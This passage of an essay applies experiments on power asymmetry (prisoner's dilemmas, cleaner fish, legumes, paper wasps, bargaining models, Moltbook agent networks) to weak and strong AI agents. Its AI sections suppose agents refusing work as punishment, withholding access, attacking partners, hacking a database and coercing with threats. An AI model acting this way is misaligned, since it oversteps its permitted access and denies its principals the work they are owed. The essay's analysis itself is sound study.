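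### Strong and weak people

People respond less predictably than cleaner fish. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had 120 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player gained 1 unit, worth 6 pence, if both cooperated, and nothing if neither did. If only one defected, the defector gained 3 units and the partner lost 2. After each round, either player could pay 1 unit to punish the other, who lost 1 unit if the punisher was a weak player and 4 if the punisher was a strong one.

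Each person played 50 rounds with a partner of the same type and 50 with one of the other type, without knowing when the game would end. Players could sit out any round, so a strong partner could not force them to keep playing on bad terms.

Cooperation in this game was all or nothing, so a player who had already switched to cooperating could not respond further to punishment. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) therefore let another 120 people choose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Each player earned 1 unit for every second both cooperated, but whoever chose the shorter time ended the interaction and got a bonus of 6 units. A strong player's punishment now took 6 units. The table shows how players treated each type of partner. The 2015 punishment figures cover players who had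 cooperated themselves.

| Player and partner | Cooperated, 2015 | Punished a defector, 2015 | Median seconds chosen, 2016 | Punished a less cooperative partner, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak with weak | 70% | 25% | 2.51 | 19% |
| Weak with strong | 77% | 31% | 3.32 | 14% |
| Strong with strong | 84% | 39% | 3.85 | 30% |
| Strong with weak | 78% | 59% | 3.24 | 41% |

Strong players punished more than weak ones, especially when their partner was weak, as Clutton-Brock and Parker's argument predicts. Weak players also cooperated more with strong partners. In the 2015 game, defecting against a cooperator earned a player 2 units more than cooperating. Punishment by strong players took an average of 2.4 units (59% of 4) from weak defectors, just enough to make defection unprofitable, while punishment by weak players took only 0.3 from strong defectors.

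Being punished did not make people more cooperative in the next round. In the 2015 experiment, defectors switched to cooperation 48% of the time if their partner had just cooperated and 10% if the partner had also defected. Among weak players who had defected against a cooperator, 43% cooperated next if the partner had not punished them and 35% if the partner had, not a clear difference. When both players were strong, punishment reduced the figure from 71% to 22%. The 2016 experiment also found no improvement after punishment.

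Weak players were less accepting of punishment than female cleaner fish. In 2015 they retaliated against strong partners in 21% of opportunities, although nobody retaliated against a weak punisher. They also sat out 19% of rounds with strong partners, compared with 12% with weak ones. In 2016 both weak and strong players retaliated against partners of either type.

Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of a strong partner's punishment may encourage cooperation even if actual punishment does not. Both can be true because the round-by-round comparison includes only people who had defected despite the threat, and they may be the hardest to influence. The threat can't explain all of the cooperation, though, because strong players cooperated about as much as their weak partners.

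The stakes may also explain why people defied strong partners. Being punished cost people a small, known sum, whereas a female cleaner fish that provokes a male could be risking her life. Strong players couldn't increase the punishment if a partner kept defecting. A defector also stayed ahead of the punisher even after a strong punishment, finishing such a round in the 2015 game with −1 against the punisher's −3.

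Some players may have punished to get ahead rather than to encourage cooperation, a motive that Raihani and Bshary consider neglected. A strong player who pays 1 to make the partner lose 4 gains 3 relative to the partner, even if the partner's behaviour never changes, while a weak player who pays 1 to make the partner lose 1 gains no such advantage. In 2015, strong players punished 9% of the time when their weak partner had cooperated, and weak players punished 4% of the time when their strong partner had cooperated. Developers that reward AI agents for beating rivals could give them the same motive.

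Bone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which senior workers suggested how much a junior partner should invest and could punish the junior for disobeying. Juniors did not obey when they knew the senior was exploiting them, but they were more likely to comply when they had incomplete information about the senior's earnings. An agent that can't tell how much its partner gains may therefore be easier to coerce as well as to overcharge.

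### Plants that cut off supplies

Legumes can impose one-sided sanctions without attacking. Soybeans and peas house bacteria called rhizobia in small root lumps called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy they could otherwise use to grow and reproduce, so a strain that fixes little might be expected to spread.

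Researchers tested the plant's response by forcing soybean rhizobia to "cheat". They surrounded the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained almost no nitrogen, which cut nitrogen fixation to about 1% of its normal rate. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system, and to single nodules. In each case the bacteria reproduced roughly half as successfully as those that could fix nitrogen. Within 48 hours, less oxygen was reaching the inside of the unproductive nodules, so the plant probably punished the bacteria by restricting their oxygen.

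The plant succeeds because it controls something that the bacteria need. The sanction can work without the bacteria understanding it or changing their behaviour, because strains that fix more nitrogen leave more descendants. Cutting off an unproductive nodule may save the plant resources, which would make the sanction easier to sustain. It would also put the sanction outside Raihani and Bshary's definition of punishment, which requires the act to leave the punisher worse off at first.

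Whether pea plants punish a mediocre bacterial partner depends on what other partners they have. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, used three strains that were genetically almost identical. One fixed nitrogen at the full rate, one at about 30% of that rate, and one not at all. Nodules with the 30% strain contained fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when the plant also housed the full-rate strain than when its other partner fixed nothing.

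The plants could not single out a cheating strain that shared a nodule with a productive one. Underwood and colleagues found that the plants sanctioned mixed nodules as a whole. An AI agent that cuts off a shared account because one agent using it performs badly would likewise punish the agents that had done their part.

### What a weaker AI agent could do

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so applying their results to AI requires inference. A stronger agent that assigns work could seriously harm a weaker one, at little loss to itself, by cutting its computing budget, giving it a bad review or blocking its access to a tool. The weaker agent can respond mainly by refusing work, withholding data or access, and reporting its partner.

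A weaker agent can punish a stronger one by refusing work, but the harm is usually limited to the time and resources the stronger agent needs to do the job itself or find a replacement. Suppose a small model runs tests for a large one. A refusal will barely affect the large model if it can run the tests itself in a minute, but could stop the project if the tests need equipment that only the small model can operate. Even when one refusal has little effect, many weak agents refusing together could do more damage.

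A weaker agent that refuses to help loses any help it was getting in return. Its owner may also mistake a deliberate refusal for a malfunction and replace the model, a risk that tit-for-tat players don't face. And a model that its developer has trained to help almost anyone may fail to carry out a threat to refuse.

**Withholding data or access.** Like the legume, a weaker agent that controls the only login to a database can cut its partner off while losing almost nothing itself, even if its other abilities are limited. It loses this leverage once the partner no longer needs access, for example after copying a fixed set of records. It would therefore do better to answer individual queries or grant access one day at a time.

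The stronger agent might also break into the weaker agent's database and take the data it needs. Suppose the weaker agent asks for a fixed amount of help each day in return for access, and the effort and risk of breaking in are as much of a burden to the stronger agent as 20 days of that help. Breaking in is then the better option if the stronger agent needs the data for more than 20 days. If better hacking skills reduce the burden to five days of help, breaking in is better for anything longer than five days. Good security therefore matters as much to the weaker agent's bargaining position as the value of the data.

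The weaker agent can report the stronger one to an owner, a marketplace or another outside authority, which can impose a far larger penalty than the weaker agent could by itself. Suppose the weaker agent loses 1 by preparing a report, and the report has a one-in-five chance of leading to a penalty of 25. The stronger agent then expects to lose 5, as much as W loses from one of S's blows in the earlier example. But the weaker agent needs evidence, and it may not be able to recognise poor work or an unfair price. The stronger agent may also give a more convincing account of what happened.

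The stronger agent may also retaliate if it learns who reported it. Bone and colleagues cite a survey of people in which fear of retaliation was the most common reason for not confronting someone who dropped litter. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, people were more likely to avoid or gossip about offenders whose behaviour they judged more morally wrong. This may be because serious offenders seem more likely to retaliate. A confidential reporting channel would protect a weaker AI agent from retaliation in a similar way.

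The weaker agent could also attack its partner directly and, as the Firefox test suggests, might do real damage. But an attack would give the stronger agent a reason to retaliate with full force, and the weaker agent's owner might be liable for the damage.

### Whether the stronger agent would feel it

A penalty can change an AI agent's behaviour only if it affects something the agent acts on. A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed, so a loss that doesn't appear in its notes or the conversation can at most affect a later version, which may be too late to help the weaker agent. Repeated small penalties may therefore work less well on AI agents than on cleaner fish, which respond within a minute.

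A clear warning may work better, because a language model can read that its partner will withdraw database access after the next missed delivery and take this into account before any harm occurs. The warning has to be credible, and the penalty must matter to the stronger agent's goals. An agent told to finish a report by Friday may ignore a poor rating from its partner, but it can't ignore losing the data it needs.

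## Leaving for another partner

A weak agent that can't punish its partner may still be able to leave. Leaving takes no strength, but it hurts the partner less if the partner can easily find a replacement.

In the 1990s, the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed biological market theory to describe exchanges in which animals can choose their partners. Traders on the more numerous side compete by offering more, so the scarce side gets better terms. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes examples in insects and monkeys. Ants protect the caterpillars of some butterflies in return for a sugary fluid, and the caterpillars offer more of it when ants are scarce. Vervet monkeys groom a group member more when it alone can provide good food than when a second member can too.

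The theory helps to predict how much help a strong player will give, which the unequal donation game left open. In one example of that game, the exchange could last if the strong player gave anywhere from 22% to 45% of its full help. Suppose five strong agents can each work with ten weak ones. If 80 weak agents want a strong partner, 30 go without, and each of those 30 would gain by accepting slightly less help than the current partners get. This pushes the amount of help towards 22%. If only 40 weak agents are looking, the strong agents have ten empty places and must offer more help to fill them.

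A weak agent's terms depend more on how many independent suppliers have spare capacity than on how many strong agents there are. A developer can run thousands of copies of a strong model, up to the limit of its computing power, but copies with the same owner have little reason to outbid each other, so the number of agents doesn't show which side is scarce.

### Clients that can leave and clients that can't

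Some clients of the cleaner wrasse can leave for another cleaner more easily than others. Visitors are mostly large fish that can reach several cleaning stations, the small territories where cleaners wait for clients. Residents are usually smaller, and their own territories give them access to only one station. When a cleaner cheats by biting a client for its mucus, visitors typically swim away and residents typically chase the cleaner, according to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026). A cheated visitor may also go to a different cleaner next time.

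Visitors should therefore get better service, but the evidence for this is mixed. Triki and colleagues note that cleaners rarely ignore visitors. However, in one of their laboratory experiments, 16 cleaners each served a resident damselfish and two species of visitor, and the three species did not differ significantly in how often they made jolts, sudden movements that usually follow a mucus bite. If anything, the damselfish jolted least. The visitors had no other station to go to, so the experiment only shows how cleaners treat visitors that can't leave.

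*The presence of territorial damselfish predicts choosy client species richness at cleaning* (Dunkley, Whittey and colleagues, 2023) reports field data on a different cleaner, the sharknose goby. At 45 stations off Tobago, the gobies cleaned clients that could choose between stations on 13.5% of 860 visits, and residents, which could not, on 12.8% of 1,111 visits. Freedom to leave made almost no difference to a client's chance of being cleaned, but these gobies seldom cheat, so clients have less reason to leave. Resident clients of the cleaner wrasse may also make up for their lack of choice by chasing the cleaner, which becomes more cooperative afterward.

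Clients can also leave partway through a cleaning. Pessina and colleagues modelled a client that stays only while the benefit of further cleaning exceeds the harm from bites. That benefit shrinks as the cleaner removes parasites, so the client tolerates fewer bites. A cleaner that wants to keep feeding should therefore cheat less as the interaction goes on, even if the two will never meet again.

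The researchers tested this in two species. The cleaner wrasse stays at its station, while the bicolor cleaner wrasse roams a large area. Clients of a roaming cleaner can't easily choose partners, because they may not find a good cleaner again and may run into one they were trying to avoid. Both species nevertheless became more cooperative during an interaction, in the wild and in feeding experiments. A weak AI agent could get similar protection by dividing a job into small parts and stopping after any part that goes badly, as long as its partner wants the remaining parts done.

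### Scarce cleaners don't always cheat more

Market theory predicts that cleaners will cheat more when they are scarce, because clients then have fewer alternatives. In an earlier experiment, researchers removed half of the cleaners from an area, but the remaining cleaners' clients did not jolt more often.

Triki and colleagues suggest that hunger explains this result. When cleaners are scarce, each one probably meets clients with more parasites and eats better, so it gains less from a bite of mucus. The researchers reanalysed field observations of 16 cleaners in Egypt and found that residents jolted less if the cleaner had just served at least three visitors in a row, for a minute or more in total. In three laboratory experiments with real clients, cleaners also caused fewer jolts if they had eaten shortly beforehand.

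Experiments that used plates of flakes and prawn, as in the study of male punishment, gave less consistent results. Well-fed cleaners ate more of the flake mixture than hungry ones before taking prawn in the first experiment, ate less of it in the second, and showed no clear difference in the third. A fourth experiment varied how unattractive the mixture was. Well-fed cleaners cheated more than hungry ones when it contained 40% flakes, but there was no clear difference when it contained 10%.

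A scarce partner doesn't always demand more, because it may already have most of what it wants and have little to gain from cheating. A strong AI agent might treat its partners well for the same reason if its task needs only a certain amount of help. It has no such reason if its owner rewards every extra dollar it earns.

### How partner choice isolates bullies

In the cleaner fish market, clients leave partners that cheat them. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations to test whether weak agents can also protect themselves by avoiding partners that would beat them in any fight.

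Their standard population has 20 agents, ranked by fighting ability. In every round each agent visits one other agent, and the two compete for a resource in a hawk-dove game. A hawk is ready to fight for the resource, while a dove shares it with another dove and gives way to a hawk. These are the payoffs in the main simulations:

| Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Hawk and dove | 1 to the hawk, 0.4 to the dove |
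| Dove and dove | 0.6 each |
| Hawk and hawk | *f* to the higher-ranked agent, 0 to the lower-ranked one |

The value of *f* runs from 0, where rank is useless, to 1, where the higher-ranked agent wins the full prize in a fight.

Agents can avoid fights by following the host-guest convention, in which the visitor plays hawk and the host plays dove. An agent that visits and hosts equally often then averages 0.7 per meeting, more than the 0.6 it would get if everyone always played dove. The opposite convention works just as well.

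The strongest agent follows the convention only while *f*, its payoff for fighting a hawk, is below 0.4, its payoff for giving way to one. Foley and colleagues call the payoff for giving way *dh*, so the general condition for abandoning the convention is *f* ≥ *dh*. Against a dove, the strongest agent always does better by playing hawk, which earns 1 instead of 0.6. Once *f* reaches 0.4, it has no reason to give way to a hawk either, so it becomes a bully and plays hawk in both roles.

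If agents meet at random, the others keep to the convention at first. Middle-ranked agents learn to give way when hosting, so even the weakest agent can usually succeed by playing hawk when visiting. But as *f* rises, more agents become bullies, and near *f* = 0.7 the convention collapses. The top half of the population then always plays hawk and the bottom half always plays dove.

In the second version of the model, agents learn from their payoffs whom to visit. The convention now survives at every value of *f*. Agents stop visiting bullies and visit those they outrank, without communicating or agreeing to do so. Bullies make up about 20% of the population at *f* = 0.7 and about 15% at *f* = 0.9.

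Bullies also earn less than their weaker neighbours. An agent gets 1 from its own visit and 0.4 from each visitor it gives way to, so a bully with no visitors earns 1 per round, while a weak agent with three visitors earns 2.2. But the bully is only partly isolated, because hosts in this model can't refuse a visit. It can still take the larger share from whomever it visits, and the host gives way because 0.4 is better than nothing.

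**Changing ranks.** In the third version, an agent's rank depends on its accumulated payoffs and is updated every 1,000 rounds. When *f* is at least 0.4, agents go through cycles. A high-ranked agent learns to bully its visitors, who then stay away, so its payoffs and rank fall. Fighting is no longer worthwhile, so it learns to give way as a host, attracts visitors again and rises in rank. Every agent goes through all the ranks, and over time they all receive the same payoff. The cycles get shorter as *f* increases, because bullying becomes tempting sooner. If agents are slow to change partners, a cycle can last longer than the whole simulation.

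The changing ranks cause some fights when agents discover that a formerly peaceful host has become a bully. At *f* = 0.6, about 11% of meetings were fights, compared with 31% when agents had fixed ranks and met at random.

For AI agents, the most important assumption in the third version is that power comes only from payoffs earned inside the network. But an AI agent's capability comes mainly from its training and from the computing power that its developer or owner pays for. It may become stronger when the developer releases a new model, even if other agents have stopped dealing with it. The version with fixed ranks is therefore a better guide. In that version, the weak can limit what a bully takes from them, but the bully stays as strong as it was. Isolation would reduce an AI agent's power only if the agent or its developer relied on income from the partners it had driven away.

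### The pull of stronger partners

In these simulations, a strong agent has nothing special to offer, so the others lose little by avoiding it. In reality, strong agents often give more valuable help than weak ones. Suppose an agent can choose between a partner of equal ability, who provides help worth 2 in every round, and a stronger partner, who provides help worth 5 but sometimes fails to deliver. If the agent gives up the same amount either way, it does better with the stronger partner as long as that partner delivers more than 40% of the time.

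People also seek out partners whose help is worth more. In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022) placed 1,080 participants in 40 networks, each participant starting with about four partners. In each of 19 rounds, participants chose one amount, from 0 to 50 units, to give to every partner. In half of the networks, the recipient got twice what the giver gave up. In the other half, the recipient's benefit rose with the giver's wealth. Every three rounds, participants could drop one partner and propose a link to someone new, which formed only if that person accepted.

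Participants gave more to richer partners in networks where a rich person's help was worth more, and less to richer partners in the other networks. When looking for a new partner, they favoured richer people in both kinds of network, but about twice as strongly in the first.

However, participants decided whom to drop mainly by how much their partners gave, and among equally generous partners they were somewhat more likely to drop the richer ones. This supports both ideas, since people left partners who gave little, as market theory predicts, and then looked for replacements who were generous and rich.

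By the end, this had left 15.5% of participants with no links. The risk was highest in networks where starting wealth was unequal and help from the rich was more valuable, even though people who ended up isolated there had cooperated more than isolated people elsewhere. Final wealth was also somewhat more unequal where help from the rich was more valuable, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

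*Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (2023) found a similar pattern in a later experiment. Participants preferred partners with large endowments and high productivity. Those with little of either had to work with each other, cooperated less well and fell further behind. Partner choice can thus punish a strong partner that cheats, but it can also shut out a weak one that has done nothing wrong.

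### Whom language models choose

Language models also tend to favour stronger partners. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), networks of agents grew over 100 steps while the agents answered questions together or debated. When one agent messaged another, the recipient decided how much text, how much reasoning and how many further rounds to devote to the exchange. Each network contained two types of agent, which in three comparisons ran on different models: GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one. The stronger model usually became more influential, meaning that it got more attention for its messages relative to the attention it gave.

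Assigned roles could reverse this. When all agents ran on the same Gemini model, those told to explain an answer became more central than those told to verify one. Debaters arguing for a position likewise became more central than those arguing against it. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave the less popular roles to the stronger Gemini model and the more popular ones to the weaker model, the agents with the popular roles still tended to dominate.

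The networks' answers got worse when unreliable agents became central, because false claims spread over successive rounds, while correct answers spread when reliable agents were central. An agent that picks partners by popularity may therefore get worse help than it could have had.

The experiment probably overstates how much popularity comes from the agents' own choices. Its software was more likely to propose types of partner that had already attracted a lot of communication, so an early lead tended to grow. The agents also decided how much attention a message deserved rather than exchanging favours, and the experiment did not test whether they would leave a popular partner that stopped helping them.

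### What agents do on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, have thousands of possible partners. If they formed lasting relationships there, they should often comment on each other's posts, but in early 2026 they rarely did. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) examined 192,410 comments from the platform's first twelve days. It linked each commenter to the post's author and counted the link as reciprocated if that author had also commented on one of the commenter's posts. Only about 1% of links were reciprocated.

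Human figures are much higher. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that online communities commonly have reciprocity of 30–60%, and that 22% of follower links on Twitter were mutual in a 2010 study. Following someone is different from commenting on a post, so the comparison is rough.

Price and colleagues also warn that their figure is a lower bound. Moltbook's interface gave them at most 100 comments per post and left out replies to other comments, so an author's reply to a commenter did not count. Many accounts also had little chance to reciprocate. A mutual link required an agent to both post and comment, and only 27% of accounts did both. Nearly half acted just once, and the median time between first and last action was two and a half minutes.

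Other ways of counting give higher figures. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, included replies to comments and found 19.7% reciprocity in the first three and a half days. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% over 40 days, with 18,855 pairs of agents interacting in both directions. All three figures are below the usual range for people.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with people. It compares Moltbook up to the end of July 2026 with six months of the discussion site Reddit in 2008, just after users there could first create their own communities. One-way exchanges dominated on Moltbook, while Reddit had more mutual exchanges and chains of replies. A shortage of users who both posted and commented can't easily explain the difference, since their share was similar on the two sites,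 at 23% on Moltbook and 20% on Reddit.

Unequal popularity doesn't fully explain it either. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares the network with random ones in which each agent has as many incoming and outgoing links as it has on Moltbook. Groups of three agents with mutual links were rarer on Moltbook than in the random networks, but so were almost all other connected patterns.

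Instructions are a likelier cause. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that a typical Moltbook agent fetches a checklist from the platform every 30 minutes, carries it out, and keeps no memory between sessions. In 91% of threads with comments, the original poster never commented. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the platform made it an explicit step in the checklist. Low reciprocity on Moltbook may therefore reflect a lack of instructions to return favours rather than a lack of ability.

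The data also can't show whether weak agents avoid strong ones, because outsiders generally don't know which model an account runs on. Even mutual comments are not necessarily an exchange of favours.

### Why reputation needs a lasting identity

The freedom to leave also benefits cheats. An agent that takes help and gives none can move on to a new victim before the first one retaliates. Indirect reciprocity can prevent this if the agent's reputation follows it, so that its next partner knows to refuse.

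Reputation can deter cheating only if agents keep the same identity. Suppose agents meet a different partner in every round, helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, and everyone helps anyone without a bad record. An agent that always helps gains 2 per round. If agents can change names freely and newcomers count as trustworthy, an agent can gain 3 per round by accepting help, refusing to give any, and returning under a new name. It does better by cheating, however well the others remember.

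One defence is to make newcomers give help once before they receive any, which requires other agents to accept that refusing a newcomer isn't cheating. An agent that keeps changing its name then loses 1 in one round and gains 3 in the next, an average of 1, so it would do better to keep its name and cooperate. But honest newcomers must also help first, and they recover that loss only if they stay long enough. The condition for this is δ ≥ *c*/*b* (here one third), the same as for direct reciprocity between equals. An agent that its owner starts for a single task and then shuts down has no reason to give the initial help.

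Requiring newcomers to build a good record by giving help may also be harder on weak agents. If the same help takes a weak agent two hours of computing and a strong one a minute, the strong agent can build a good record, ruin it and start again more often.

An agent's record may describe a predecessor even if its name never changes, because its owner can replace the underlying model overnight. If a thousand copies of an agent share one name, a few can earn a good reputation that the rest exploit. Copies with separate names can praise each other to create a false history of good conduct. In data from Moltbook, Price and colleagues found the same post title 413 times, which they consider consistent with a coordinated campaign.

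Moltbook's reputation score, karma, would be a poor guide to a partner's past behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that karma had almost no correlation with how active an agent was, and that the agent with the most karma had written only four posts. Registering takes one automated request, after which a human confirms the account by email and with a post on the social network X. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 93% last acted more than two days before the 40-day study ended, so most records described agents that were no longer active.

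Without lasting identities, agents can't keep bullies isolated either. The simulated agents in *Avoiding the bullies* learned whom to avoid by visiting the same individuals repeatedly. If a bully came back under a new name, agents would visit it again until they learned to stay away. Similarly, a reef fish may run into a roaming cleaner it was trying to avoid.

A record attached to an agent's owner would be harder to escape, because people and companies can't change their identity as easily as they can open a new account. It would also hold owners responsible for every copy they run. But a small owner with one new agent would still start without a record, while a large developer's newest model could benefit from the reputation of earlier ones, even if it behaves differently.

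## Outside options and the loss of mutual dependence

An agent that could leave its partner may get better terms without ever leaving. Those terms depend on how well each side would do if they failed to agree, and a stronger agent can often change this for both of them. It may learn to do without its partner's help, or threaten to make the partner worse off than if they had never met.

### How the alternatives divide the gains

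Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent can produce 100 together. Each has a disagreement point, which is what it ends up with if they don't agree, including any harm the other then does to it. The Nash bargaining solution is the split that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. If the agents can divide the output in any proportion and have equal bargaining power, each gets its disagreement point plus half of what remains after both disagreement points are subtracted from the 100.

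| Strong agent's disagreement point | Weak agent's disagreement point | Left to share | Strong agent gets | Weak agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| 95 | 10 | nothing | 95 (no deal) | 10 (no deal) |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 85 | 15 |

If the strong agent's disagreement point is 95 and the weak agent's is 10, they make 105 apart and only 100 together, so they stop cooperating. The weak agent loses its partner but still gets 10 on its own.

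In the last two rows, the weak agent ends up worse off than if it had never met the strong agent. It can make 20 alone and gets 25 by cooperating. The strong agent then threatens to block the server that the weak agent works on, which would reduce the weak agent's disagreement point to 0. The weak agent now accepts 15, because it would otherwise get nothing. Their joint output is still 100, so the strong agent's extra 10 comes entirely from the weak agent.

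If *d*_S and *d*_W are the two disagreement points, the strong agent gets

(100 + *d*_S − *d*_W) / 2.

A threat therefore helps the strong agent only if carrying it out would hurt the weak agent more than the strong one. If the strong agent would also lose 5 by blocking the server, it gets 82.5 instead of 85. If it would lose 20, it gets 75, the same as without the threat. The weak agent must also believe the threat, and it has less reason to if the strong agent would gain nothing by carrying it out.

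An outside option is what a party could get by leaving, either alone or from someone else. It doesn't always work as a disagreement point. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) explains the outside option principle from economics. If a party has to end the relationship to take its alternative, the alternative matters only when it is better than what bargaining would bring. Suppose neither agent earns anything while they argue, and they would split the 100 equally without outside offers. If the strong agent has an offer of 60 elsewhere, it gets 60 and the weak agent gets 40. Raising the weak agent's outside offer from 10 to 30 would change nothing, since it already gets 40.

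Under the Nash solution, with disagreement points of 60 and 10, the weak agent gets only 25, because the strong agent can earn its 60 while the dispute lasts. An agent that can keep earning during a dispute is therefore in a better position than one that would have to abandon the project first.

### Threats that nobody carries out

Cant distinguishes bargaining, in which two animals keep adjusting to each other, from threats, in which one of them can make a final move that ends the relationship or does lasting damage. Animals probably can't bind themselves to carry out a threat when doing so wouldn't benefit them, so their threats to leave are credible only when they would be better off leaving.

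A stronger partner then does best by giving the weaker one only slightly more than it could earn elsewhere. Suppose the two agents earn 100 together, while the weak one could earn 20 elsewhere and the strong one 70. If the strong agent gives its partner 21, it keeps 79. If it offers only 19, the partner leaves and the strong agent drops to 70. When both sides understand this, the weaker one never leaves, and an observer sees no threat. To find out whether the threat matters, researchers have to change the outside options.

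Grinsted and Field (2017) studied paper wasps in southern Spain in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*. In spring, female wasps build nests in small groups. One female produces most or all of the offspring, and her subordinates forage for them. Subordinates that forage more are more likely to die, and so less likely to inherit the nest.

The researchers first checked that the wasps had somewhere else to go. They removed 66 nests and released one subordinate or new arrival from each. At least 41 of these females joined another nest or started one with others, and only two nested alone.

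They then changed the alternatives in nine local populations. In three, they removed most nests and their wasps to free nesting sites. In another three, they also released one female from each removed nest to provide possible partners. They left the last three as controls. Subordinates on 43 undisturbed nests foraged significantly less than the controls when both sites and partners were available. When only sites were available, the drop was small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). A free site is probably of little use to a wasp without a partner, since nests with one female often fail.

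Grinsted and Field conclude that dominant females had to accept less help because their subordinates had better alternatives. Less competition for prey is an unlikely explanation, since both treatments thinned out the nests equally but had different effects on foraging. *Biological markets in cooperative breeders* (Grinsted and Field, 2017) found that other available nests offered wasps payoffs as high as those at the nests they had chosen, and that dominants could not easily replace a female that had joined them.

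The cichlids that work in return for being allowed to stay in a territory respond similarly. Cant describes an experiment in which helpers reduced their effort when they had a chance to breed independently. In laboratory work that Grinsted and Field cite, larger helpers, which were more likely to breed soon, also became less submissive.

However, Heg, Bergmüller and colleagues report in *Cichlids do not adjust reproductive skew to the availability of independent breeding options* that subordinate cichlids did not get a larger share of reproduction when they had better alternatives. In an experiment on a social bee, better alternatives also had no effect on how females shared reproduction. Cant concludes that there is little evidence that threats to leave affect competition over breeding, partly because many subordinates do better by waiting to inherit. But Branconi, Barbasch and colleagues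 (2020), in *Ecological and social constraints combine to promote evolution of non-breeding strategies in clownfish*, found that fish that normally wait years for a breeding position did leave when the researchers made the journey less dangerous. An outside option may therefore reduce what a weaker party gives without increasing what it receives.

Threats of attack can also work with little fighting. In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, the dominant female marks a challenger with a chemical, and other workers then hold the challenger down. This makes a challenge so dangerous that high-ranking subordinates seldom try one.

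According to Cant, an effective threat must do serious harm, fall on the individual that misbehaved, and be known to both sides. Evicted meerkats and banded mongooses can often return to the group, so the threat of eviction deters them less than it deters some reef fish, which would have nowhere to go.

A weak AI agent's threat to leave has little effect if its partner expects it back the next day. The agent also has a reason to exaggerate its other offers, though it could make the threat more credible by showing its partner a binding offer from someone else, which an animal can't do. But a strong agent may be unable to respond even to a credible offer if its owner has fixed its terms in advance. Cant suggests that dominant wasps may benefit in a similar way from rarely leaving the nest, because they then know little about their subordinates' alternatives.

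### When a weaker partner is still worth hiring

A strong agent can gain from trading with a weak one even if it is better at every task. The reason is comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up by doing a task.

Smith (2024) applies this to humans and AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by running an AI engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI doctor produces five times as much as the human, but running it means giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. It makes more sense to use the computing power for engineering and leave the medicine to the human doctor.

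Smith argues that making computing power more abundant doesn't remove this reason to trade. A richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so using it for anything else still means giving something up. The argument requires a constraint that limits AI but not humans, and computing power is one because human brains don't use any.

Unlike people, weak AI agents use compute, so the argument holds less well for them. Suppose a weak agent does 1 task per unit of compute, and a strong agent needs 10 units to run and does 30 tasks. An operator with 10 spare units can run ten weak agents and get 10 tasks, or copy the strong agent and get 30. If the strong agent does only 5 tasks, the operator does better to hire the weak agents. The two choices are equal when the strong agent does 10 tasks, or one per unit.

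The result depends on output per unit of compute, so a large model may write better summaries than a small one and still be the wrong choice if it needs twenty times the compute. That leaves plenty of routine work for small models today.

Comparative advantage doesn't protect a weak agent from being replaced if it gets less out of compute at every task. Suppose a strong agent can use each unit of compute to do three routine tasks or one hard one, while a weak agent can do one routine task and no hard ones. The weak agent's comparative advantage is in routine work, yet moving a unit of compute to the strong agent triples the routine work done with that unit. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the similar point that if AI can replace human workers and uses fewer physical resources, it would be more productive to spend the resources that keep people alive on more AI.

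Copying has limits, however. A phone may be able to run the weak agent but not the strong one, so the strong agent can't use the phone's computing power. An operator with 16 units can run one strong agent, and the 6 units left over are too few for a second but enough for six weak agents. A developer may also limit how many copies a customer can run. Copying a model also doesn't copy another agent's password, private records, or permission to enter a building's control system.

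If the weak agent's owner has 10 units of compute that could run either agent, the owner can sell 10 tasks of the weak agent's work or rent out the hardware to run the strong agent, which can complete 30 tasks. The owner can still trade the hardware, but the weak agent no longer has anything to trade.

### Whether the stronger side would trade, take or ignore

The best-known case against relying on trade is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2024. Like Smith, Yudkowsky writes about humans and AI, and the AI he considers is far more capable than people.

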